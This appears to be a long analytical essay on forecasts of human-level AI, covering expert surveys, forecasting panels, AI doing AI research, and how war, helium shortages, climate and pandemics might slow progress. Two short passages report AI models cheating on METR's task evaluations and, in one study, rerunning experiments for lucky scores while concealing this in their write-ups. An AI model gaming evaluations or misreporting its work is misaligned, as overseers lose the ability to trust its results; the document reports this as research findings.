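Kurzweil expected the technology for emulating a person by 2040. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if modelling the neurons' electrical behaviour is enough. The history of wiring maps suggests a longer wait. Between the worm in 1986 and the fly in 2024, the largest complete map of an adult brain or nervous system doubled in size about every 4.3 years. At that pace, a mouse map would arrive in about 2062 and a human one in about 2107. But this trend is drawn from only two maps, and AI now does much of the tracing that people once did by hand, so both dates could be decades too late.

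A brain emulation could match the brain's abilities without matching its hardware, because it would run on ordinary chips and probably use vastly more energy than the brain. But given what language models can already do, by the time engineers can emulate a person, they will probably not need emulation to match human thought.

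## What do forecasters say, and how have they done?

Comparisons with the brain are a poor way to predict dates, so most forecasters now rely on trends in AI and on their own judgment. Their median dates for something like human-level AI range from 2027 to 2098. Some of this spread reflects real disagreement, but forecasters also define the event differently, and a small change in a question can move the answer by decades.

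### What AI researchers expect

Since 2016 the research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. It asks when there will be high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning that machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey, gives the year by which respondents thought HLMI as likely as not:

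| Survey | Even odds of HLMI by | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. It invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About a tenth replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less at such venues.

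When AI Impacts asked instead when all occupations would be automated, the answer was 2098, 56 years later. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports an even wider gap in the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, who gave 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for all occupations. These dates look inconsistent, since machines that did every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job. In 2023, at least, no respondents contradicted themselves, because AI Impacts put the two questions to different people, according to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

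AI Impacts does not know what causes the gap, though differences in definition and wording probably contribute. In 2023, before answering the question about occupations, that group had to give dates for the automation of particular jobs, such as surgeon, and of a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about the hardest jobs would naturally make their answer later. If someone thought of 30 difficult jobs and gave each an independent 90 percent chance of automation by 2042, the chance for all 30 would be 4 percent (0.9³⁰). Someone who reads "every task" may picture ordinary tasks and not the hardest ones. The change of question moved the date about three times as far as eight years of progress in AI did.

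### A panel and a forecasting site

The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a regular survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting world events). LEAP's definition of AGI excludes physical work. To qualify, a commercial system must outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

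In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert in April and May 2026 gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance of it happening before 2039 and a 75 percent chance before 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median date of 2047.

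The 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving this century. If we include the 20 percent chance that it doesn't, the experts' figures imply roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, with even odds in the late 2050s. The forecast also depends on what panel members will agree on, and people can disagree about the same systems. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that in an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers, 22.3 percent said that AGI already existed, while 52.4 percent said that reaching it would take a fundamental discovery. The poll's definition of AGI was a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person.

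Experts estimated that 23 percent of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The institute mistakenly presented this as a 23 percent probability of the scenario, then corrected the wording after criticism in the forum discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to contribute. In March 2026 its forecast date for "strong AGI" was about November 2033, according to ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026). To qualify, a single system has to withstand two hours of questioning by judges trying to tell it from a human, do well in exams on many subjects, write working programs and assemble a complicated model car. The date therefore depends partly on robotics, though only for the model car task.

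### The forecast that returned to 2027

The AI Futures Project is a small group of forecasters known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. Its forecasts have since moved both later and earlier. By the end of 2025, its model's forecast for superintelligence was 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's August forecasts, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), were only slightly earlier.

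The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. The term refers roughly to the point at which an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, the one who expected it soonest had given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. In November they also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

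Their main reason was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR judged that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had in the past, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which is about what you get if speed-ups multiply (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). Three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4 percent even in their most aggressive model.

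They then tried several methods. Extending the recent trend in how well AI chooses experiments gave July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks it has automated gave late 2027, and staff reports of how much AI speeds them up gave mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, gave February 2027. These dates are close together, but they depend on a few overlapping measurements, several of them from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. METR's range was also wide, from 1.3 to 3. At the low end, the same calculation gives a speed-up of 1.2, which would hardly justify a new forecast.

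Other forecasters also moved their dates closer. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts now thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He added that many people were only making changes they should have made months earlier. AI Impacts' surveys give this some support, since respondents have moved their date closer in every survey since 2016. If forecasters have taken all the evidence into account, nobody should be able to predict the direction of their next revision.

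### How accurate have forecasts been?

Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) compares forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. Todd, who writes about AI, is also a forecaster for the LEAP panel, so some of the forecasts were his own.

| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
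| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026, with the Navier–Stokes problem |

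Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and only company leaders tended to be too optimistic. Things the leaders said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months.

The last row of the table is the worst miss, at 28 years. It comes from the same AI Impacts survey that gave 2042 for HLMI, so researchers expected machines to do every task better than people 12 years before a machine solved a famous mathematical problem. Respondents may have thought of that problem as beyond ordinary work because no human had solved it. But the order of the two dates suggests that the 2042 forecast does not come from a coherent picture of what machines will do first.

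Another measure came close to the LEAP forecasters' year-end prediction within three weeks of the survey opening. METR estimates the length of software task that a model can complete 80 percent of the time, where length is the time a human expert would take. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos.

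Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether AI would keep improving at the faster pace it had shown since 2024, so he often forecast a pace midway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores grow. If a score doubles from 2 to 4 percent in one period, the same progress may later raise a score from 10 to 20 percent, but he had expected closer to 12.

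By contrast, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) found mostly predictions that were too early. It tracks 11 of the most publicized AI predictions and, by September 2026, counted five as settled. The only one that had come true was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The other four were all too early, including Hinton's prediction that radiologists would soon be obsolete and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

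Five predictions are a small sample, and the most publicized ones are likely to be the boldest. Counting hits and misses also treats a prediction that comes true six months late the same as one that is off by decades, so the count is compatible with Todd's finding that company leaders' predictions were only slightly too early. Todd's evidence is limited too, because most of his questions are about the same 18-month surge. A forecaster who misjudged the surge would get most of them wrong, so they are closer to one or two independent tests than to a dozen.

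Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that none has appeared. Some forecasters were too cautious about AI companies, but Todd's median forecast of $225 billion in yearly revenue for the leading developers by the end of 2026 may prove too high. He also cites an estimate that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in *AI 2027*, which makes that scenario a little too fast but still one of the most accurate forecasts.

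Progress on long tasks is becoming harder to measure. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that METR could not settle on an estimate of the length of task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, because the model cheated so often. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

### Wilczek's estimate after seven years

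In his 2019 talk, Wilczek thought artificial intelligence would take "decades, if not centuries" to outstrip human intelligence. It took seven years to do so in solving famous open problems in mathematics. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Machines have not yet outstripped people at ordinary professional work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two named in the title, which have the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Machines are further behind in improvised physical work, despite rapid progress this autumn.

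Task parity is therefore arriving piece by piece, and Wilczek's estimate could still be right for the last pieces. Several of the forecasts do not differ much from his:

| Forecast | Date | Years after Wilczek's talk | Does physical work count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher (AI Futures Project) | 2027 | 8 | No |
| Strong AGI (Metaculus) | 2033 | 14 | One assembly task |
| HLMI (AI Impacts) | 2042 | 23 | Yes |
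| AGI (LEAP), if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | 31 | No |
| All occupations (AI Impacts) | 2098 | 79 | Yes |

Machines now match humans in energy use on some tasks, such as competition mathematics, but they still need far more data. Wilczek did not predict when machines would match humans in either.

His chapter's estimate of "many decades" for substrate parity still looks reasonable, because engineers have made little progress on wiring and growth. None of the forecasters above gives a date for parity, presumably because few people now think machines need it.

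### Can AI do AI research?

The earliest forecasts depend on AI taking over AI research, which requires what researchers call taste, the judgment to choose good problems and experiments and to interpret the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the part of taste that concerns experiments. The study gave each model eight research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model proposed experiments, and a separate coding agent ran them on one H100 chip and reported back, until they had used 40 hours of chip time. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the study compared each model with the best human attempt at each problem. If that expert needed 20 hours to reach a score and a model needed ten, the model counted as twice as efficient.

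Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37). A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. But their final scores, regardless of how quickly they reached them, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration.

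Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' submissions for new ideas and found that every component already existed in the literature. The same was true of the human experts' submissions, so the test may have been too short for invention. A bigger concern is that the models had a clear score to aim at, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of an older model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, though with so few problems the drop could be chance.

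In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether two AI models could invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the researchers' paper, and each was given 3,000 hours of chip time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, and 15 percent after allowing for how much its method slowed training. Anthropic's Fable 5 found nothing useful. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and concealed or played down this fact in their write-ups. Newer models that apparently remembered the researchers' paper still failed to match its results.

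The two studies are compatible because a model can be excellent at choosing the next experiment towards a fixed goal and still be poor at seeing which new idea is worth pursuing. Agents showed the same weakness when they spent six days on the questions behind two unpublished research papers. They ran hundreds of experiments but kept following unpromising directions. The researchers who wrote the original papers scored the results 1 and 2 out of 6, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*.

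Models also disagree with people about which research is promising. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research, for 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had strong opinions. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for chance and an estimated 77 percent for another human researcher. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared over 90,000 AI proposals with the papers human researchers went on to write, and found that models were reasonably good at identifying the directions a field was taking but worse at turning them into concrete approaches. Both studies measure agreement with people, so a model with better judgment than the field would also score badly. Given the results of the other tests, though, the simpler explanation is that the models' judgment is worse.

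This is consistent with METR's estimate that Anthropic is moving twice as fast, because Anthropic's researchers can choose the research directions and leave much of the rest to AI. It is hard to say what will happen once AI chooses the directions too.

### Will AI keep speeding up its own development?

Making overall progress 1.7 times as fast can require a larger speed-up in the work that AI accelerates. If 40 percent of research time is spent waiting for experiments to run, and AI speeds up only the other 60 percent, that part has to go 3.2 times as fast.

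What happens next matters more for the date than the speed-up so far. Imagine that some milestone would have taken ten more years at the old pace, and that progress is now 1.7 times as fast:

| What happens to the pace from now on | Time to the milestone |
|---|---|
| It doubles every year | 2.3 years |
| It stays the same | 5.9 years |
| It halves every five years | 12 years |

People can therefore accept the same measurements and still disagree by a decade. The pace could rise because better AI does better research, or fall because research gets harder as researchers use up the easier ideas. Economists often describe this with a formula:

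growth rate of S = R / S^β

Here S is how efficient AI software has become, R is the amount of research effort, and β sets how quickly research gets harder. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) estimated β for several industries. Chip-makers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years for four decades, but by the end doing so took 18 times as many researchers as at the start. The number of transistors rose about three million-fold over those decades, so β was about 0.2, since 3,000,000^0.2 is roughly 20, close to the 18-fold rise in researchers.

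If AI does the research, R grows along with S. Suppose R is proportional to S^a. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(a − β), so progress accelerates if a is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. With the chip industry's β, progress accelerates if a tenfold improvement in AI software multiplies research effort by more than 1.6, which seems easy. But Bloom and colleagues found a β of about 3 for the American economy as a whole, which would require the same improvement to multiply research effort more than a thousandfold. Nobody has a reliable value of β for AI software, and a small error in it can change the forecast from acceleration to slowdown.

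Research also requires experiments, which need chips. Better software cannot quickly multiply the supply of chips, because factories take years to build. Sceptics conclude that AI will improve gradually over decades, an argument set out in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. Others usually reply that cleverer researchers get more out of each chip, and that about half of AI's progress since 2020 has come from better algorithms. But researchers found those algorithms while their computing power was growing fast, and might have found far fewer if it had been fixed. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* treats this as a major unknown. AI labs have never had far more research talent than computing power, so progress under those conditions could stall or become extremely fast.

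Jaffe and Sherburn put their own results into the AI Futures Project's model. The chance that improving taste alone could sustain an accelerating loop rose from 51 to 88 percent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, which assumes that the three-month doubling time continues and also holds in AI companies' much larger projects. If AI models improve more slowly at picking problems than at designing experiments, the true effect will be smaller.

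### Does physical work count?

Whether a definition includes physical work cannot explain most of the spread between surveys. Leaving it out would normally be expected to produce earlier dates, since language models are far ahead of robots, but LEAP's experts gave 2050 for non-physical work alone, while AI Impacts' respondents had given 2042 for all tasks, including physical ones. The two surveys did reach different people and set different conditions, and LEAP's was a severe one because it required a single system to excel in every non-physical occupation.

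It matters more for the forecasts that expect AI to accelerate its own development. That acceleration can happen almost entirely on computers, so a superhuman AI researcher could arrive in 2027 while robots still failed at much household work. The AI might then help design better robots, but people or machines would still have to build and test them in real homes.

Forecasts also differ in how long they expect employers to take to adopt AI. *My AI Opinions* gives even odds that AI able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs will exist by 2034. It gives a 25 percent chance that AI will actually be doing half of them within three years after that, and even odds within ten. Personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. AI has spread faster so far, but hospitals, courts and schools have to change their rules before a machine can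 take over a job there.

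## Could war, climate change or disease slow progress?

Forecasts of AI usually assume that factories, power stations and laboratories will keep working. Wilczek made this explicit by excluding catastrophic wars, climate change and plagues from his estimate. Such a disaster could destroy the computers AI runs on, cut off the supply of new ones, or kill or impoverish researchers. Since he wrote, a pandemic has disrupted the chip industry and a war has damaged data centres, giving some evidence of how much these shocks matter.

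### The chip factories of Taiwan

AI is most exposed to war in Taiwan, which China claims. According to DW's *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks* (2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes over 90 percent of the most advanced chips used in AI. Al-Eqtisadiah's *حرب الـ10 تريليونات دولار*, an Arabic account of a Bloomberg Economics study, puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips at 62 percent. The lower figure probably reflects a broader definition of "most advanced", so the higher one is the better guide for AI.

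An invasion of Taiwan could stop its chip factories even if no bomb hit them. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) quotes Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, as saying that nobody could run them by force because they need constant contact with suppliers and engineers in Europe, Japan and the United States. Either side might sabotage the factories, staff might refuse to work, or foreign suppliers might disable the factories' software remotely. Moving production elsewhere would take years, because other advanced factories have little spare capacity and engineers must adapt each chip design to a new manufacturing process.

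TSMC is already spreading its production. In July 2026 it raised its planned American investment to $265 billion, for 12 chip and packaging plants, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). But a Taiwanese economist quoted in bne IntelliNews' *Limited shift of TSMC’s advanced chips to US expected* (2026) thinks that less than 15 percent of its most advanced production will be in the United States by 2029. The economist spoke before the July announcement, but new plants take so long to build that the added investment can hardly change that share by 2029. Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* describes the American government's goal as meeting 40 percent of domestic demand for advanced chips by about 2029.

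A war would also damage the economies that pay for AI. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6 percent of world output, more than the COVID-19 pandemic or the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 did. Raymond Greene, who heads the unofficial American embassy in Taiwan, says the economic damage could exceed that of World War II (Focus Taiwan, *Economic impact of Taiwan Strait conflict could exceed WWII's*, 2026), but he may have a reason to emphasize the damage because his job includes deterring such a war.

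A complete halt in chip production would slow AI progress but not stop it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips, higher spending and better algorithms together increase effective computing power about tenfold a year, with algorithms contributing a factor of three. If no new chips arrived for three years and algorithms kept improving at that rate, effective computing power would grow 27-fold instead of 1,000-fold. That would leave developers about 1.6 years behind normal growth, with about a thirty-seventh of the effective computing power they would otherwise have had. The loss would probably be larger, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms and some of the old chips would fail.

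### What the Iran war has done so far

In early March 2026, after American and Israeli air strikes on Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a near miss damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, power cuts and water damage from firefighting, in a statement reproduced in The Indian Express' *Iran strikes AWS infra*. The sites were still offline in September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026).

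Tangermann (2026) reports in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* that some customers lost data permanently. Exact copying is one of the great advantages of machines, but it protects only what someone has copied to another place. A developer can easily keep copies of an AI model on several continents, because a trillion parameters at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on one hard disk. The chips are much harder to replace.

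The war has affected chipmaking mainly by reducing the supply of helium. Chipmakers use the gas to cool silicon wafers, find leaks in vacuum chambers and carry reactive chemicals. Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* finds no workable substitute for these uses. Qatar produced about a third of the world's helium until Iranian strikes hit its main plant and the fighting closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which it exports. Neon could replace helium in cooling, but a physicist quoted in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) says it might cost 10,000 times as much.

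In March, Tom's Hardware warned that a helium shortage was weeks away from affecting chip factories. The shortage was still going on in October, according to CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* (2026). Yet in November a chemist told Marketplace that she had not heard of any company closing a plant. She is only one person, but a major closure would have been hard to miss. The South Korean chipmaker SK Hynix says it has large stocks and several suppliers. Chipmakers can also outbid people who want helium for balloons.

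The blockade contributes much more to the helium shortage than the physical damage does. According to Hindustan Times' *Iran War Chokes Off Helium Supply Critical for AI*, the damage cut Qatar's annual helium exports by 14 percent and could take up to five years to repair. The lost exports are less than 5 percent of world supply, so most of the shortage would end if ships could sail again.

An industry does not reliably diversify its suppliers after a shock. South Korea looked for other sources after the helium and neon shortages that followed Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, according to Jacobs in *Drone strikes halt a third of the world's helium supply*, but it still bought nearly 65 percent of its helium from Qatar in 2025. Taiwan became more dependent on Qatar, whose share of Taiwanese rare-gas imports rose from 46 to nearly 88 percent in four years, according to Hsiao (2026) in *Taiwan's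 semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*.

AI progress does not seem to have slowed during the war, since the proof about the Navier–Stokes equations came in the war's seventh month and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in its ninth. But the war was a mild test, because it spared the chip factories and the main AI laboratories.

### War as a stimulus, and nuclear war

Wars have also advanced computing. British codebreakers built Colossus, an early electronic computer, to read German messages, and the US Army paid for ENIAC, a more general machine, to calculate the paths of shells. During the Cold War, the American military and space programme bought nearly all of the first integrated circuits, before they were cheap enough for civilian use. But war can also destroy such work, as when Allied bombs hit Berlin in 1943 and destroyed Konrad Zuse's Z3, the first working programmable computer.

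A government at war would very likely spend more on AI, especially for weapons, intelligence and code-breaking. Whether the extra spending made up for the war's damage would depend on where the fighting was. In the Second World War, American factories were beyond the reach of enemy bombers, and the parts of early computers came from many suppliers. A war over Taiwan would begin at the chip industry's most important site, and replacing a chip factory takes years even with ample funding.

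Nuclear war would be far worse. It would destroy data centres and power grids, and could kill many AI researchers, who are concentrated in a few cities such as San Francisco and London. Smoke from burning cities might also block sunlight and ruin harvests. Scientists disagree about how much smoke would rise high enough to do this, but one 2022 study estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people. Survivors would have little food, power or labour to spare for AI.

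### Heat, water and single suppliers

Climate change acts more slowly, and most of its direct effects on computing are problems that money can solve. Data centres have to get rid of heat, which is harder in hot weather. When London reached 40 degrees in July 2022, cooling failures shut down parts of Google's and Oracle's data centres there. Operators can install stronger cooling, but it uses more electricity or more water. Evaporating a kilogram of water removes about 2.4 million joules, so a one-gigawatt data centre that lost all its heat this way would need

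10⁹ ÷ (2.4 × 10⁶) ≈ 420 kilograms a second

or about 36 million litres a day. Where water is scarce, operators can cool with air or sealed water circuits instead, at a higher cost in energy.

Chip factories also need a lot of very pure water. In 2021, during Taiwan's worst drought in decades, the government stopped irrigating large areas of farmland while TSMC brought in water by lorry, and its factories kept running. A rich industry can usually outbid its neighbours for water, though voters may not always allow it. Drought can also cut the power supply, as in August 2022, when the Chinese province of Sichuan had so little hydroelectricity that the authorities closed factories for more than a week.

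Extreme weather does the most damage when it hits a place that makes much of the world's supply of a part or material. Floods in Thailand in 2011 closed plants that made a large share of the world's hard disks, and prices roughly doubled. In 2024 Hurricane Helene stopped mining at Spruce Pine in North Carolina, the main source of the very pure quartz used to make crucibles for melting silicon. The mines restarted within weeks. Climate change did not necessarily cause either event, but it makes heatwaves and heavy rain more severe.

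None of these cases delayed computing by more than a year or two. Climate change could cause a longer delay if it led to wars, mass migration or repeated harvest failures, but those effects would probably take decades to build up. They therefore matter much more for Wilczek's upper limit of a few centuries than for forecasts about the 2030s.

### COVID-19 and worse diseases

COVID-19 caused a chip shortage, but mainly by changing demand. Carmakers cancelled orders in early 2020 because they expected to sell fewer cars, while people working at home bought more computers. When carmakers wanted chips again, the factories were full, so they built millions fewer cars. Yet chipmakers' total sales rose from $412 billion in 2019 to $556 billion in 2021, when they shipped a record number of chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are right that even a mild pandemic can disrupt the supply chain, but this one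 did not reduce total chip output.

The COVID-19 pandemic set back some researchers more than others. In an April 2020 survey of about 4,500 American and European scientists, the average working week had fallen from 61 hours to 54, with laboratory scientists and parents of young children losing the most time. Researchers who did not switch to studying the virus also started about a third fewer projects that year, and some of this loss may not have shown until later. AI researchers, who can do most of their work from home, announced GPT-3 and the protein-folding program AlphaFold 2 in 2020.

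A far worse disease would keep essential workers away from power stations, ports and chip factories, which can't be run remotely for long. Chipmaking is especially vulnerable because so many of its suppliers have no substitute. If it depended on 50 such suppliers, each with an independent 95 percent chance of staying open, the chance that all 50 would stay open is only 8 percent (0.95⁵⁰). That figure is unreliable for a pandemic, which would hit many suppliers at once, but chipmakers would run out of supplies if even one supplier stayed closed for long enough.

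Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite an estimate that a pandemic like the 1918 influenza, which they say killed about 1 percent of humanity, now has a 1 percent chance of occurring each year. That gives an 18 percent chance over 20 years. They put its death rate at ten times that of COVID-19, which fits the official count of COVID-19 deaths. Using estimates of excess deaths, which include unreported deaths, it would be only about three to five times as high. They also expect AI to speed up vaccine development but make it easier to design a dangerous germ.

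### The odds of derailment

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote their paper for a contest about AI that could quickly and affordably learn to do nearly all valuable work at roughly human cost. They listed ten conditions for such AI, estimated the chance of each if the earlier ones were met, and multiplied the results:

| Condition | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
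| AI learns faster than people | 40% | Not needed |
| It costs less than $25 an hour to run | 16% | 75% |
| Good, cheap robots exist | 60% | 90% |
| Industry builds enough chips and power stations | 46% | 99% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 95% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 95% |
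| Depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 98% |
| All conditions | 0.4% | 41% |

The arithmetic is correct. War, pandemics and depressions together have about a 40 percent chance of derailing progress before 2043 (1 − 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95). But removing these risks would raise the very low total to only 0.7 percent. Most of the pessimism is about technology. For instance, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume that a brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, at least a thousand times the top of Carlsmith's plausible range.

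Allyn-Feuer and Sanders combine a 40 percent chance of a severe war by 2042 with a 75 percent chance that it causes enough delay to miss the date. The 40 percent relies on forecasts that China has a 36 to 71 percent chance of attacking Taiwan within 15 years, and both of those numbers are weak. The lower one extends a five-year forecast that gave a 14 percent chance of any conflict with at least 100 deaths, which could be a clash at sea that left Taiwan's factories running. The higher one comes from polls in which about 8 percent of international-relations experts predicted a conflict within a year. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrongly treat this share of experts as an 8 percent chance each year.

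They raised their estimate because they think AI progress makes war more likely. A country that saw a rival close to automating most work might attack before losing its own exports and military power. This is plausible, though such a country could also steal the technology, build its own or negotiate.

The figures for disease and economic depression are rougher still. The chance is put at 5 percent each for natural and engineered pandemics. The figure for depressions is based on one that slowed technology in about 200 years of American history, which gives a 10 percent chance in 20 years, and on the assumption that half of such depressions would cause enough delay. Patent applications did fall by over 40 percent in that one case and did not regain their earlier peak until the 1960s, but that period also includes the Second World War.

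A common objection to multiplying probabilities like this is that people fail to adjust the later estimates to assume that the earlier steps succeeded. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver suggested that Donald Trump had to pass six stages to win the Republican nomination, with even odds at each, which gave him about a 2 percent chance. But a candidate who has passed five stages is stronger than expected and has better than even odds at the sixth. Similarly, if AI already learns faster than people and costs less than $25 an hour, investors will be eager to build chip factories, and 46 percent may be too low.

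Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discuss this example and say that they adjusted their estimates. They also point to the 41 percent for 2100 as evidence that their method can give high answers. That figure shows that multiplying the estimates need not produce a tiny number, but it doesn't show that they adjusted each estimate enough. The method would also give too low an answer if it left out other routes to the same result, for instance if AI could transform the economy without good robots.

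Overlap also matters for the shocks. A world war could cause both a depression and an epidemic, so war would already account for some of the futures lost to those two. If it accounted for all of them, the chance of avoiding derailment would be 70 percent instead of 60. When such AI arrives has a larger effect. If the yearly risk is constant, a 40 percent risk over 20 years is only about 12 percent over five, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advise anyone who expects such AI within five or ten years to reduce their derailment figures substantially.

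Deliberate slowdowns differ from these other disruptions, although the table treats them the same way. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate a 30 percent chance that regulation will cause enough delay to miss 2043, and they also allow for a powerful but expensive AI that warns people to slow down. A government or company that chooses to slow down keeps its factories, researchers and knowledge intact, can limit the restrictions to work it considers dangerous, and can reverse the decision later. It may also welcome the delay as time to make AI safer. A forecast should include the chance of such a choice, but the delay would not be evidence of how hard it is to match biology.

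### Why shocks matter more to long forecasts

A simple model shows how the effect of shocks depends on the length of a project. Suppose the work needs W years without interruption, serious shocks arrive at an average rate of h a year, and each one costs d years. The average time to finish is then about

T = W(1 + hd)

and the chance of at least one shock during the work is 1 − e^(−hW). If there is one shock per century on average and each costs 20 years, then h is 0.01, hd is 0.2, and the results are:

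| Years of work | Average time to finish | Chance of at least one shock |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 years | 5% |
| 25 | 30 years | 22% |
| 75 | 90 years | 53% |
| 200 | 240 years | 86% |

The average rises by a fifth in every row, but the chance of a delay grows with the length of the project. A five-year project will most probably finish on time, with a small risk of finishing 20 years late. In this model, a 200-year project typically suffers two shocks and has only a 14 percent chance of avoiding them altogether. Someone who forecasts AI for 2031 can therefore mention war only as an exception, but Wilczek's estimate runs to a few centuries, which makes shocks too likely to treat that way.

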